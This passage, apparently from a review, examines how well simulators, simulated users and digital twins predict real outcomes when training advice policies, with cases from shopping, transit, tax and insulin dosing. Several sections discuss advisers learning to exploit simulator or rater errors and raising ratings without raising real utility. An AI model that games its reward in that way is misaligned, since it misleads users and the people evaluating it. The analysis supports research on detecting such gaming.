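With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit falls from 18 with no hindsight to 0.09 after 50 steps. But the derivation assumes that the steps follow the real course of events, so a long simulation in a wrong world model can still favour phone A.

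### Whether the shopping experiments could show the problem

The shopping environment is a poor place to find this kind of exploitation. The world model has little to predict, since a television's resolution is listed in its description and the model doesn't have to forecast how long the television will last or whether the customer will enjoy it. The attributes are also random, so the adviser can't learn to push a brand that the world model consistently overrates.

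In a closer test, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70B world model with the adviser's own model, Llama-2-7B, which simulates outcomes less accurately. Under PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which is within the margin of error, while the average rating rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Exploitation would widen the gap between rating and utility in this way, but the change is small and has other possible explanations. Hindsight from the weak world model was still much better than none. The experiment provides little evidence about a world model with a consistent bias, because it changed the model's size and not the direction of its errors.

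The researchers could easily test this directly in this environment. They could make the world model report that every product of one brand meets the customer's requirement, train an adviser on those outcomes, and count how often it recommends the brand. Because they know every product's true attributes, they could also measure the harm. Another test could use the descriptions that don't say whether a product has a certain feature. If the world model tends to assume that such products have the feature, the adviser should come to recommend them more often during training.

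The paper does report a failure with a different cause. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 dishwasher, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the $950 one, found that it had the racks, and had no reason to complain, because the simulation showed only the product the customer bought. A rater can't penalize an adviser for hiding a better option without learning about the untaken options too. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the rater this information, which they call oracle hindsight, and found that ratings and utility then rose together. Where outcomes have to be predicted, though, showing the rater more simulated outcomes also gives the world model's errors more influence on the rating.

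### When the user is simulated too

The independence argument doesn't apply at all to the simulated customer, who reads everything the adviser writes. If a phrase sways the simulated customer but not real ones, the adviser can learn to use it.

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. The scenarios also came from the training data, so the check doesn't show whether the simulated customer stays realistic once training has changed how the adviser talks.

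In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of what happens after training. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a human. The other was the same model further trained on what real people wrote in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Two other language models scored each conversation, and these scores were the training reward. Afterwards, 283 people worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn.

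| Simulated user in training | Score with the role-playing user | Score with a user neither assistant had met | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. The two trained assistants got almost the same score from the role-playing user, so a developer who tested only with that user would have missed the difference between them.

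Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user ranked the assistants in the right order but still exaggerated the gain. The assistant from role-play training scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, although people saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the same models supplied the training reward and scored this test, so the assistant may have learned to get high scores from them. The comparison is rough because the simulated conversations covered many topics, while the people did only writing tasks.

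Making the role-playing user more lifelike helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant beat its untrained version 55% of the time after training with the basic role-playing user, 60% when that user started from real opening messages, 61% when its instructions included a persona, and 68% with the user trained on real messages. Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly help, but enlarging the model trained on real messages from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate from 68% to 75%.

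People in this study judged replies as they read them, before any consequences, so their choices are immediate ratings of the kind that misled the customers in Liang and colleagues' experiments. A 58% preference is good evidence that people liked the assistant, but not that its advice would have served them better.

### How far simulated users are from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people, without training any model. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 airline and retail problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, most of which made its job easier. People often wrote very short messages (29% of turns, against 1% for a user played by GPT-4o), left out details and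 got annoyed, while simulated users were polite and gave all the information at once. Simulated users also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1's overall rating was higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

On an index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. A model trained on human messages from WildChat scored only 62.0, and the agent solved fewer problems with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty following complicated role instructions. Together with Suh and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that a simulated user learns the behaviour of a particular setting, and that each new kind of advice needs its own check against people. In a small trial, prompting for more human behaviour moved some habits closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

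*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to evaluate the assistant after every turn from the user's point of view. This could make the ratings more realistic, but ratings given during a conversation still come before the outcome, so an adviser could still earn high ratings by raising false hopes.

In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) improved the descriptions that tell simulated users whom to imitate. Their system reads a real conversation and describes what the person wanted and how they tend to behave. A simulated user follows this description in a new conversation, and a judge model compares the two conversations and explains what the description missed. They call this "hindsight feedback", but it concerns the description, not the outcome of advice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the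 average resemblance between simulated and real conversations rose from 3.4 to 4.9 after one round of corrections and to 6.1 after ten. They then trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the improved descriptions directly, and these led to more faithful simulations than GPT-5.5's descriptions did.

Part of the gain could come from descriptions that reveal more of the conversation they are meant to reproduce, although Mehri and colleagues also report improvements on tasks the description didn't cover. The harder problem for training an adviser is that each recorded conversation shows only how a person reacted to what the assistant said. A simulated user could fit these records perfectly and still wrongly predict how the same person would have reacted to different advice.

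## Economic, social and epidemic simulators compared with what happened

A simulator fitted to people's behaviour under one policy can fail under another, because people may behave differently once the policy changes. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas, who made the argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies.

Suppose a government has occasionally cut the tax on new cars for one month without warning. Dealers normally sell 100,000 cars a month, but they sold 150,000 in the months with a cut. A simulator fitted to these figures would predict that a cut every December would sell 50,000 extra cars a year. But once buyers know the cut is coming, many who would have bought a car in October or November would wait for it.

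| Cars sold | October | November | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax cut | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Cut every December, simulated | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 350,000 |
| Cut every December, real | 65,000 | 65,000 | 180,000 | 310,000 |

The simulator underestimates December sales, yet it makes the policy look five times as effective as it is. The error comes from using records of surprise tax cuts to predict the effect of an expected one. Confounding isn't the cause, because the records would show only the effect of a surprise cut even if the government had chosen the months at random.

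This matters for scoring policy advice because such advice usually proposes changing the conditions in which people formed their recorded habits. Training an adviser in the simulator makes the problem worse. An adviser trained in the car simulator would recommend increasingly frequent tax cuts, because the simulated buyers never learn to wait for the next cut.

Economists responded with *structural models*, which derive people's behaviour from their preferences and what they can afford. If those preferences stay the same under a new policy, the model can predict how behaviour will change. (The AI Economist, a tax simulator covered in the next section, lets simulated workers relearn their behaviour under each tax policy.) A few researchers have tested whether the preferences do stay the same.

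### A forecast made before the trains ran

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. According to his account in Access Magazine (2002), his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

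The difficulty was that nobody had ever taken the train. McFadden used a *discrete choice model*, which treats each way of travelling as a bundle of features such as time and cost. In the simplest version, option $j$ gets a score $V_j$ based on its features, and the probability that a traveller chooses it is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

The choices people make between cars and buses show how much weight they give to time and cost. A model can use those weights to score a planned train from its timetable and fare. If the car scores −1 and the bus −2, 73% of travellers drive and 27% take the bus. Adding a train that scores −2.5 gives 63% for the car, 23% for the bus and 14% for the train. This simple version always takes riders from the other options in proportion to their shares, which is unrealistic if the train appeals mostly to people who now take the bus.

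McFadden's predictions for journeys to work were close to what commuters did.

| | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The BART figure was off by 0.1 percentage points, but the figure for driving alone was off by 4.1, so the close match for BART was probably partly luck. The BART figure was still far closer than the official forecast, which Access Magazine gives as about 15% of work trips. BART's own forecast of total ridership was also too high. According to Access Magazine (2016), it expected 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the 131,400 who rode.

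Other rail forecasts were much less accurate than McFadden's. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded rail projects then operating in the US, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. When the federal government began funding such projects, it ranked them by forecast ridership relative to cost, so it was choosing by simulated score. Because of the optimizer's curse, the winners' forecasts would have been too high even if nobody had inflated them, and cities that wanted money also had a reason to inflate theirs. The article argues that forecasts became more accurate after they counted for less in funding decisions. McFadden did not face this pressure, since BART was already under construction.

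### A school subsidy tested against an experiment

Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor families whose children attended school. The government introduced it as an experiment and randomly assigned some families to a control group that didn't receive the money at first. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used this experiment to test a structural model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They fitted the model to data on families who had not received a subsidy, namely the control families and the treated families before the programme began.

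The model could still predict the effect of one because children's wages varied. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so a subsidy for attending works much like a lower wage. In a simplified version, let $y$ be the family's other income, $w$ the child's wage, $g$ the subsidy, and $s$ equal 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. The family can spend

$$y + w(1-s) + g s = (y+g) + (w-g)(1-s).$$

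The right-hand side describes a family with no subsidy, a higher income and a lower child wage. For example, suppose a family has a weekly income of 300 pesos, a child who could earn 100 and a school subsidy of 60. It can spend 360 if the child attends school and 400 if the child works instead. An unsubsidized family with an income of 360 and a child who could earn 40 has the same two options. If the records contain families like the second one, their choices indicate how the first is likely to choose.

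Wolpin and Todd then compared the model's predicted effects with the effects measured in the experiment, and the predictions tracked the measurements. The clinical world models in an earlier section lacked this kind of test, which compares a simulated treatment effect with a randomized one. Their test is a little weaker than McFadden's in one respect, because the treated families' outcomes already existed when Wolpin and Todd published their model. Readers have to trust that those outcomes didn't influence its design.

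The prediction also depends on parents treating a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages, but money paid on condition that a child attends school may be worth more or less to a family than money the child earns. The experiment supports the assumption for the subsidy that the government actually paid. Wolpin and Todd then used the model to compare subsidies that the government didn't pay, and there are no experimental results to check those predictions against.

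### Epidemic projections for conditions that did not occur

Epidemiologists often publish several *scenario projections* at once, such as the number of hospital admissions if 30% of people get vaccinated and the number if 50% do. At most one scenario comes true, and usually none does exactly, so comparing a projection with later events can mislead.

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, divide the gap into two parts. Let $x$ be the scenario and $x^*$ what really happened. If $m(x)$ is the model's projection and $y(x)$ the outcome that would really follow from $x$, then

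$$m(x) - y(x^*) = \big[m(x) - y(x)\big] + \big[y(x) - y(x^*)\big].$$

The first bracket is *model miscalibration*, the error the model would have made even if the scenario had come true. The second is *scenario deviation*, the difference that arises because the scenario did not come true.

Suppose a model projects 900 admissions at 50% vaccination, but only 40% of people get vaccinated and there are 1,000 admissions. The projection is 100 below the actual count. If 700 people would have been admitted at 50% vaccination, the model was 200 too high, and the scenario deviation of −300 (700 minus 1,000) more than offset that error. Howerton and Lessler suggest also reporting the sum of the absolute values of the model error and the scenario deviation, here 500, so that a model doesn't look accurate only because the two partly cancel.

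They argue that miscalibration is what matters for judging a model, because people made decisions based on the scenarios it projected. Measuring it requires $y(x)$, the outcome under conditions that didn't occur. Running the model again at 40% vaccination would show its error there, but two models with the same error at 40% can have very different errors at 50%. Howerton and Lessler therefore compare three ways to estimate the missing part:

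1. **Use only the scenarios that came close.** If vaccination reached 48%, compare the 50% projection directly with the real number of admissions.
2. **Estimate how the error changes.** Run the model again for each state with the vaccination rate that the state really reached. Then fit a curve to the errors and read off the error at 30% and at 50%.
3. **Estimate the missing outcomes.** Fit a statistical model to the real vaccination rates and admissions across states, use it to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50%, and compare the projections with those estimates.

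The tests of these methods used simulated epidemics in 50 locations, where the true outcome of every scenario could be calculated. Vaccination in each location reached a random level between 30% and 50%. The models being judged used assumptions about how contagious the disease was and how people mixed that were wrong to varying degrees.

The first method was systematically biased, as a standard epidemic model shows. If each case would infect 2.5 others in an unvaccinated population and the vaccine protects completely, about 50% of people catch the disease at 30% vaccination, 35% at 40% and 19% at 50%. A perfect projection for 50% vaccination would therefore look 16 percentage points wrong if only 40% were vaccinated. Using 2.6 infections per case instead of 2.5 would cause an error of less than 3 points. A small difference in the scenario can easily outweigh the model error that the method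 is supposed to measure.

The other two methods came closer to the true errors. Across 20 combinations of model and scenario, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated spread of errors from the true one in 14 cases with the second method and 10 with the third. The third method required data on how contagious the disease was in each location, and it somewhat overestimated epidemics at low vaccination where the disease spread fastest. But this error was the same for every model, so the method could still be used to tell which model was better. Howerton and Lessler prefer the third method in most cases, and recommend the second when the epidemic models capture something that a statistical model would miss, such as herd immunity.

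These results come from favourable conditions, because vaccination rates were random and so unrelated to how bad an outbreak would otherwise have been. In reality, a severe outbreak may persuade more people to get vaccinated, which would give the third method the same confounding problem as any other analysis of records. A weakness of the second method is that modellers who already know the outcome have to rerun their models without using that knowledge. Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan when designing the scenarios, and choosing conditions that can later be measured.

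### Language models as participants in experiments

Researchers can also use a language model to predict the result of a social experiment. They give the model a profile of an imaginary participant and the material a real participant would see, then ask how this person would answer. They repeat this for many profiles, with and without the treatment, to predict the average effect.

A model can be accurate about people's answers, the average effect of a treatment, or how individuals differ, but accuracy about one doesn't guarantee accuracy about the others. In a hypothetical experiment, half the participants read a message before deciding whether to sign a petition. Without the message 60% sign, and with it 70% do, because it persuades some people and dissuades nobody.

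| Simulator | Answers it gets right | Predicted effect (truth: +10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts that everyone signs | 65% | 0 |
| Knows who would sign without the message, but ignores the message | 95% | 0 |
| Predicts the right shares, but assigns the answers to people at random | 55% | +10 points |

The simulator with the fewest right answers predicts the effect of the message perfectly, but the one that gets 95% of the answers right is useless for deciding whether to send it.

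Agreement on answers is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a September 2026 study in which 27 language models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been right about 79.3% of the time. A second test asked only whether a person would like or dislike a post. Most answers were likes, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which corrects for that imbalance and gives guessing a score of 50%. The best models scored about 65.5%.

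The evidence on average effects is more encouraging. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments run on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulated the participants. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

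A high correlation means that the model largely gets the order and relative size of the effects right, but their absolute size can still be wrong. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a newspaper report on the version published in *Nature* in July 2026, GPT-4 overestimated the effects roughly twofold, as did human forecasters. This matters little to an adviser choosing between two messages that cost the same, but a lot to one deciding whether to send a message at all. If a campaign is worth its cost only when it raises support by at least 4 points, an adviser who relies on a predicted gain of 6 points will wrongly recommend it when the real gain is 3. Halving the predictions would correct this on average, but the need to halve them only became apparent from comparing them with real experiments.

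taz reports that GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies involving field experiments. Field experiments are the more relevant test for policy advice because a policy has to change what people do, often weeks later and amid many other demands on their attention. Survey experiments usually measure what people say shortly after reading something.

To tailor advice to different people, an adviser needs to know not just the average effect but also the *interactions*, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, one message may work better for the young and another for the old. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

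### Digital twins of individuals

A more ambitious approach is to simulate real people one by one. The largest public dataset for this is Toubia and colleagues' *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, reasoning ability and circumstances. A language model given all of one person's answers in its prompt acts as that person's digital twin.

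Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the people in this dataset to take part in 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and 1,784 people completed at least one. To measure the accuracy of each answer, the researchers divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

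| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The accuracy of about 0.75 that Laudy cites in support of language-model simulators comes from this study. It is much less impressive next to the other figures, since a model given no information about the person did almost as well.

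Correlation is the better measure of whether twins capture differences between people. If answers are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 means that when two people answer a question differently, their twins' answers are in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An earlier study with twins based on long interviews reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. That figure can be high just because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and disagrees with others.

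The twins weren't reliable about averages either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes it about as informative as asking ten real people.

Errors that are the same for every option cancel out when the options are compared, but some of the twins' errors favour particular options. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, so an employer who used them to compare hiring methods would overrate hiring by algorithm. The twins also tended to give the right answer when people didn't. One study tested knowledge of fees and surcharges, and if the twins can already answer correctly about fees, a policy of disclosing them would probably look pointless. An adviser optimized against these twins would learn both errors.

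Better models may not fix this by themselves. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off. A 2026 study of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments, reported in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, offers a possible explanation. Models trained only to predict text predicted people's answers better than versions further trained as assistants, and the gap grew with each generation of the Qwen models. Assistant training seems to push models towards helpful and correct answers, which are often not the ones people give.

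Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, separate averages from individuals most clearly. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 data and found that twins can reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differ from the average. Shuffling a set of twin answers among the participants who received the same treatment would leave the average effect unchanged, even though each answer would then belong to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues suspected that many of the 12 studies had little to do with what the twins knew about people. They therefore added a study of what Democrats and Republicans think the other side believes, where a person's party should help a lot. Newer models and more personal information improved some results there, but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher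 would need. (A later section explains how to combine simulated and real participants statistically.)

As the first section explained, an adviser needs to know only the average effect among people with the same recorded features, not the effect on each individual. But the low correlations suggest that the twins use those features poorly.

### Policies unlike any tried

The successful predictions in this section all concern new options that involved familiar trade-offs. Commuters already traded time against money before BART opened, and parents already weighed school against a child's wage before the Progresa subsidy. A structural model can use those past choices to predict responses to a new option because it specifies which features of the option matter. But its output doesn't show whether an important feature is missing. For example, a commuting model based on time and cost would not have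 predicted how many people would stop commuting once they could work from home.

Language models are easy to apply to an unprecedented policy because nobody has to list the relevant features, but this also makes it hard to know what a prediction is based on. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to stick with the default option, as people do. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result appears in the text the model learned from. A record of successful predictions on well-known experiments may therefore reflect memory, and is weak evidence of how the same model would do on a policy that nobody has written about.

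A policy's effects can also change with its scale. Paying the subsidy in a few hundred Mexican villages hardly changes wages for child labour elsewhere. But if Mexico pays it to every poor family in the country, employers may have to offer the remaining child workers more, which would draw some children back out of school. An experiment in scattered villages can't reveal this, so a model that matches the experiment perfectly can still be wrong about the national programme. Similarly, a message may work on people who see it once in a survey, but they may have stopped reading it by the tenth time they see it.

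Researchers could measure how quickly a simulator's error grows as policies become less familiar by fitting the simulator to small subsidies and predicting the effects of larger ones that have already been tried. This would give at least a rough value for the extrapolation penalty that Laudy's framework leaves open. For a policy less familiar than any of those tested, the error could still exceed the trend, and the only direct way to find out is to try the policy on some of the people it is meant for.

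## Trials of simulator-optimized advice on real people

Researchers have trained policies in simulators and then tested them on online shoppers, paid players of economic games and hospital patients. These trials measure a policy's effects without relying on the simulator's predictions. If the researchers also report what the simulator predicted for the same comparison, readers can see how much of the predicted gain occurred in the trial. Only one of the four studies below does this in full.

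### A search engine trained on simulated shoppers

When a customer searches on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, the search engine picks goods to show, and the customer buys something, turns the page or leaves. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulator of these customers and trained a search policy in it to maximize purchases. One network generated customers and their searches, and another imitated how customers react to a page of results. A third was trained to distinguish imitated sessions from recorded ones, and the imitating network earned a reward when the third classified its sessions as recorded.

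The data were unusually good because the team first let a search engine act at random for some real customers, which rules out confounding, and collected about 400 million records.

Even so, a powerful training method could easily produce a policy that did well in the simulator but poorly on the real site, for the reasons given in the earlier section on optimization. The engine's action $a$ is a list of numbers, and in most of the records its norm $\|a\|$ (its length as a vector) was small. Shi and colleagues therefore reduced the reward $r$ for larger actions:

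$$r' = \frac{r}{1 + \rho\,\max(\|a\| - \mu,\; 0)}.$$

The penalty, set with $\rho = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, halves the reward for an action of length 1.01. On the real site, the policy trained with this penalty sold more goods, with a higher total value, than the one trained without it.

They then compared the penalized policy with two search engines that had learned directly from the same records. One imitated the actions that had led to purchases, and the other also avoided the actions that had not.

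| Search engine | Page views that led to a purchase |
|---|---|
| Imitates successful actions | 9.6% |
| Also avoids unsuccessful actions | 9.8% |
| Trained in the simulator | 10.1% |

The simulator-trained engine's purchase rate was 5% higher than the first engine's and 3% higher than the second's. The paper gives no margins of error for these rates. Reliably telling 10.1% from 9.8% takes about 160,000 page views per engine, which is not many for a site of this size.

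These gains can't be compared with simulated ones, because the simulated tests measured the policy against a random engine instead of the two real competitors. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also points out that the engine's actions in the simulator have no effect on what the user does in the next round. A policy that sold more today by annoying customers would therefore not lose their later business in the simulator.

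### A redistribution rule trained on imitated players

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind reported the most complete comparison of simulated and real results in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They trained a system to share out money in a game so that players would vote for its rule.

Four players each receive some coins in every round and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines each player's share. One player always gets 10 coins, while the other three get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. The researchers trained networks to imitate the contributions of more than 4,000 earlier participants. These virtual players voted for whichever rule tended to pay them more relative to the coins they had received, because this ratio had best predicted people's votes in pilot studies. The researchers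 repeated the cycle, adding data from new human players each time.

The final rule pays players mainly according to the share of their own coins that they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted for a final paid game. The rivals were:

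- **strict egalitarian**, which divides the fund equally;
- **libertarian**, which returns each player's own contribution plus 60%;
- **liberal egalitarian**, which pays according to the share of their coins that players contribute.

| Rival | Simulated votes for the AI's rule | Real votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 63.7% | 66.1% (513 of 776) |
| Libertarian | 54.5% | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
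| Liberal egalitarian | 51.5% | 53.8% (951 of 1,768) |

The simulated figures are averages over the five levels of inequality. The paper's text gives a real share of 54.5% for the last rival, but the counts it lists for each level work out to 53.8%.

The AI's rule did better with people than in the simulator against all three rivals, whereas a rule that exploited flaws in the simulator would have done worse with people. However, the size of its simulated lead depended partly on how strongly the researchers set differences in pay to affect virtual players' votes, because a weaker effect moves every result towards 50%. They found that a wide range of settings led to similar rules, so the setting mattered more for predicting the margin than for designing the rule.

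The simulator also failed to predict how the vote would change with inequality, which the averages don't show. It predicted that the AI's rule would get between 51% and 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. The real share was 64.5% when all players received 10 coins, but 43.5% when three of them received only 2. Four people who have just played together don't vote independently, so chance could account for part of this difference. Still, a designer who trusted the simulator would have expected the AI's rule to win narrowly even in the most unequal groups, where it got fewer votes than its rival.

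Koster and colleagues also trained a second rule the same way, but with virtual players who adjusted their contributions to maximize their own earnings instead of imitating people. This rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who made up a majority of voters. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitated players. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well. This is unusually direct evidence that a better simulator can produce better advice, because the researchers changed how the virtual players behaved and let real people compare the resulting rules.

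The researchers also trained 61 people to divide the fund. These human referees practised on the virtual players and earned £2 for every vote they won. About 63% of the players in that experiment preferred the AI's rule. But the referees had at most about an hour of training, while the AI had trained on millions of simulated games.

### Tax schedules tried on paid participants

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built the tax simulator mentioned in the previous section, in which workers adapt to the taxes they face. Four workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally. Some workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between periods of high and low income.

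The planner could change the rates ten times per game. In simulation, its policy improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the strongest alternative, rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

In the human trial, the researchers replaced this policy with a fixed set of tax rates taken from the simulations, called "Camelback" after the shape of its graph. Groups of four people in the US played for real money under Camelback, the Saez rates, US federal rates and no tax, in random order. On equality and productivity combined, Camelback did significantly better than no tax and about as well as the Saez rates.

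Camelback only matched the Saez rates in simulation, as it did with real people, so the trial does not show that a simulated gain of 16% disappeared. This agreement is weak evidence for the simulator, because productivity varied so much between games that a real difference between the two sets of rates could have gone undetected. In a second batch of games, Camelback beat all three alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players, a better result than the simulation had suggested.

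The researchers also removed trading from the version of the game that people played, because they couldn't find an interface that people could use easily enough. But in simulation, more trade was one reason the AI's taxes produced more equality than the Saez rates. People also blocked each other from reaching wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

Zheng and colleagues excluded 14 of the 125 games because the players in each game together produced less than 1,000 coins' worth. They had seen connection problems and inactive players in some games, so the aim was reasonable. But taxes can also reduce production, so this rule could remove the games in which a tax schedule did the most harm. Excluding games based on connection logs would have avoided this problem.

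### Insulin doses for hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an insulin-dosing policy on patients. Their system, RL-DITR, learned from the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes who had received insulin in hospital. A patient model predicts how blood glucose will respond to a dose, and a policy trained inside that model recommends doses. Training also rewarded the policy for imitating doctors, to keep its doses within a reasonable range.

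On held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, which is large relative to the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. The policy's recommended doses differed from the doctors' by an average of only 1.10 units.

Before treating anyone with the policy, the researchers compared its doses with those a panel of experts chose for 40 patients. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. This is a useful safety check, but it can't show that the policy is better than the experts, because any improvement on their doses would count as an error.

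Sixteen patients then received doses based on its advice for five days. Doctors reviewed the recommendations and adopted 90.2% of them.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time in the target range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below the target range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe low blood glucose. These results support a larger trial, but they don't show how much the policy helped, because the study had no control group. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, and all ate hospital food and were under the care of specialists, so their glucose would probably have fallen with ordinary care too.

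If ordinary care alone would have lowered blood glucose by 2.0 mmol/L, the policy would account for only 0.5 of the 2.5 mmol/L drop seen here. A randomized trial would need about 360 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming patients' results vary as much as they did at the end of this study. Wang and colleagues call for a large randomized trial at several hospitals.

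### The simulator that replaced animal tests

In type 1 diabetes the body makes too little insulin. An *artificial pancreas* combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller, the program that sets the dose. Developers used to test controllers on animals before trying them on people. In 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for those animal trials, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

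The simulator combines equations for how the body processes meals, glucose and insulin with models of sensor and pump errors. Its 300 virtual patients are 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, the acceptance covers preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including artificial pancreases, new types of insulin and glucose sensors.

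So the FDA accepted the simulator as a way to decide what to try on people, not as a replacement for human trials. *Diabetes Technology* likewise explains that the simulator can run a full day of treatment in under two seconds, which lets developers test extreme situations and reject poor designs, but that good performance in the simulator doesn't guarantee good performance in patients. The simulator can be useful for this purpose even if it exaggerates how well the best controllers work. Passing a dangerous controller would be a more serious mistake, though a carefully supervised first trial on people gives some protection against that.

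*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out how the body's response to insulin changes during the day, so the same meal had the same effect on glucose at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Nothing in those versions would lead a controller to learn different doses for different times of day, and a high score couldn't reveal the omission. The 2017 version added these daily changes.

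Researchers sometimes read more into the FDA's decision than it supports. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a new controller on 20 simulated patients and rightly describes this as a step before research on people. But it also cites the FDA's approval in calling the simulator extremely reliable. A simulator can meet the standard for replacing an animal test without meeting the much higher standard of correctly predicting how much better one controller will be than another in patients.

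### A trial of the service is not a test of the twin

Wang and colleagues call RL-DITR a digital twin system. Besides the twin's predictions, their 16 patients had frequent glucose measurements, a fixed diet and doctors who could reject any dose. A trial like this measures the combined effect of all of these.

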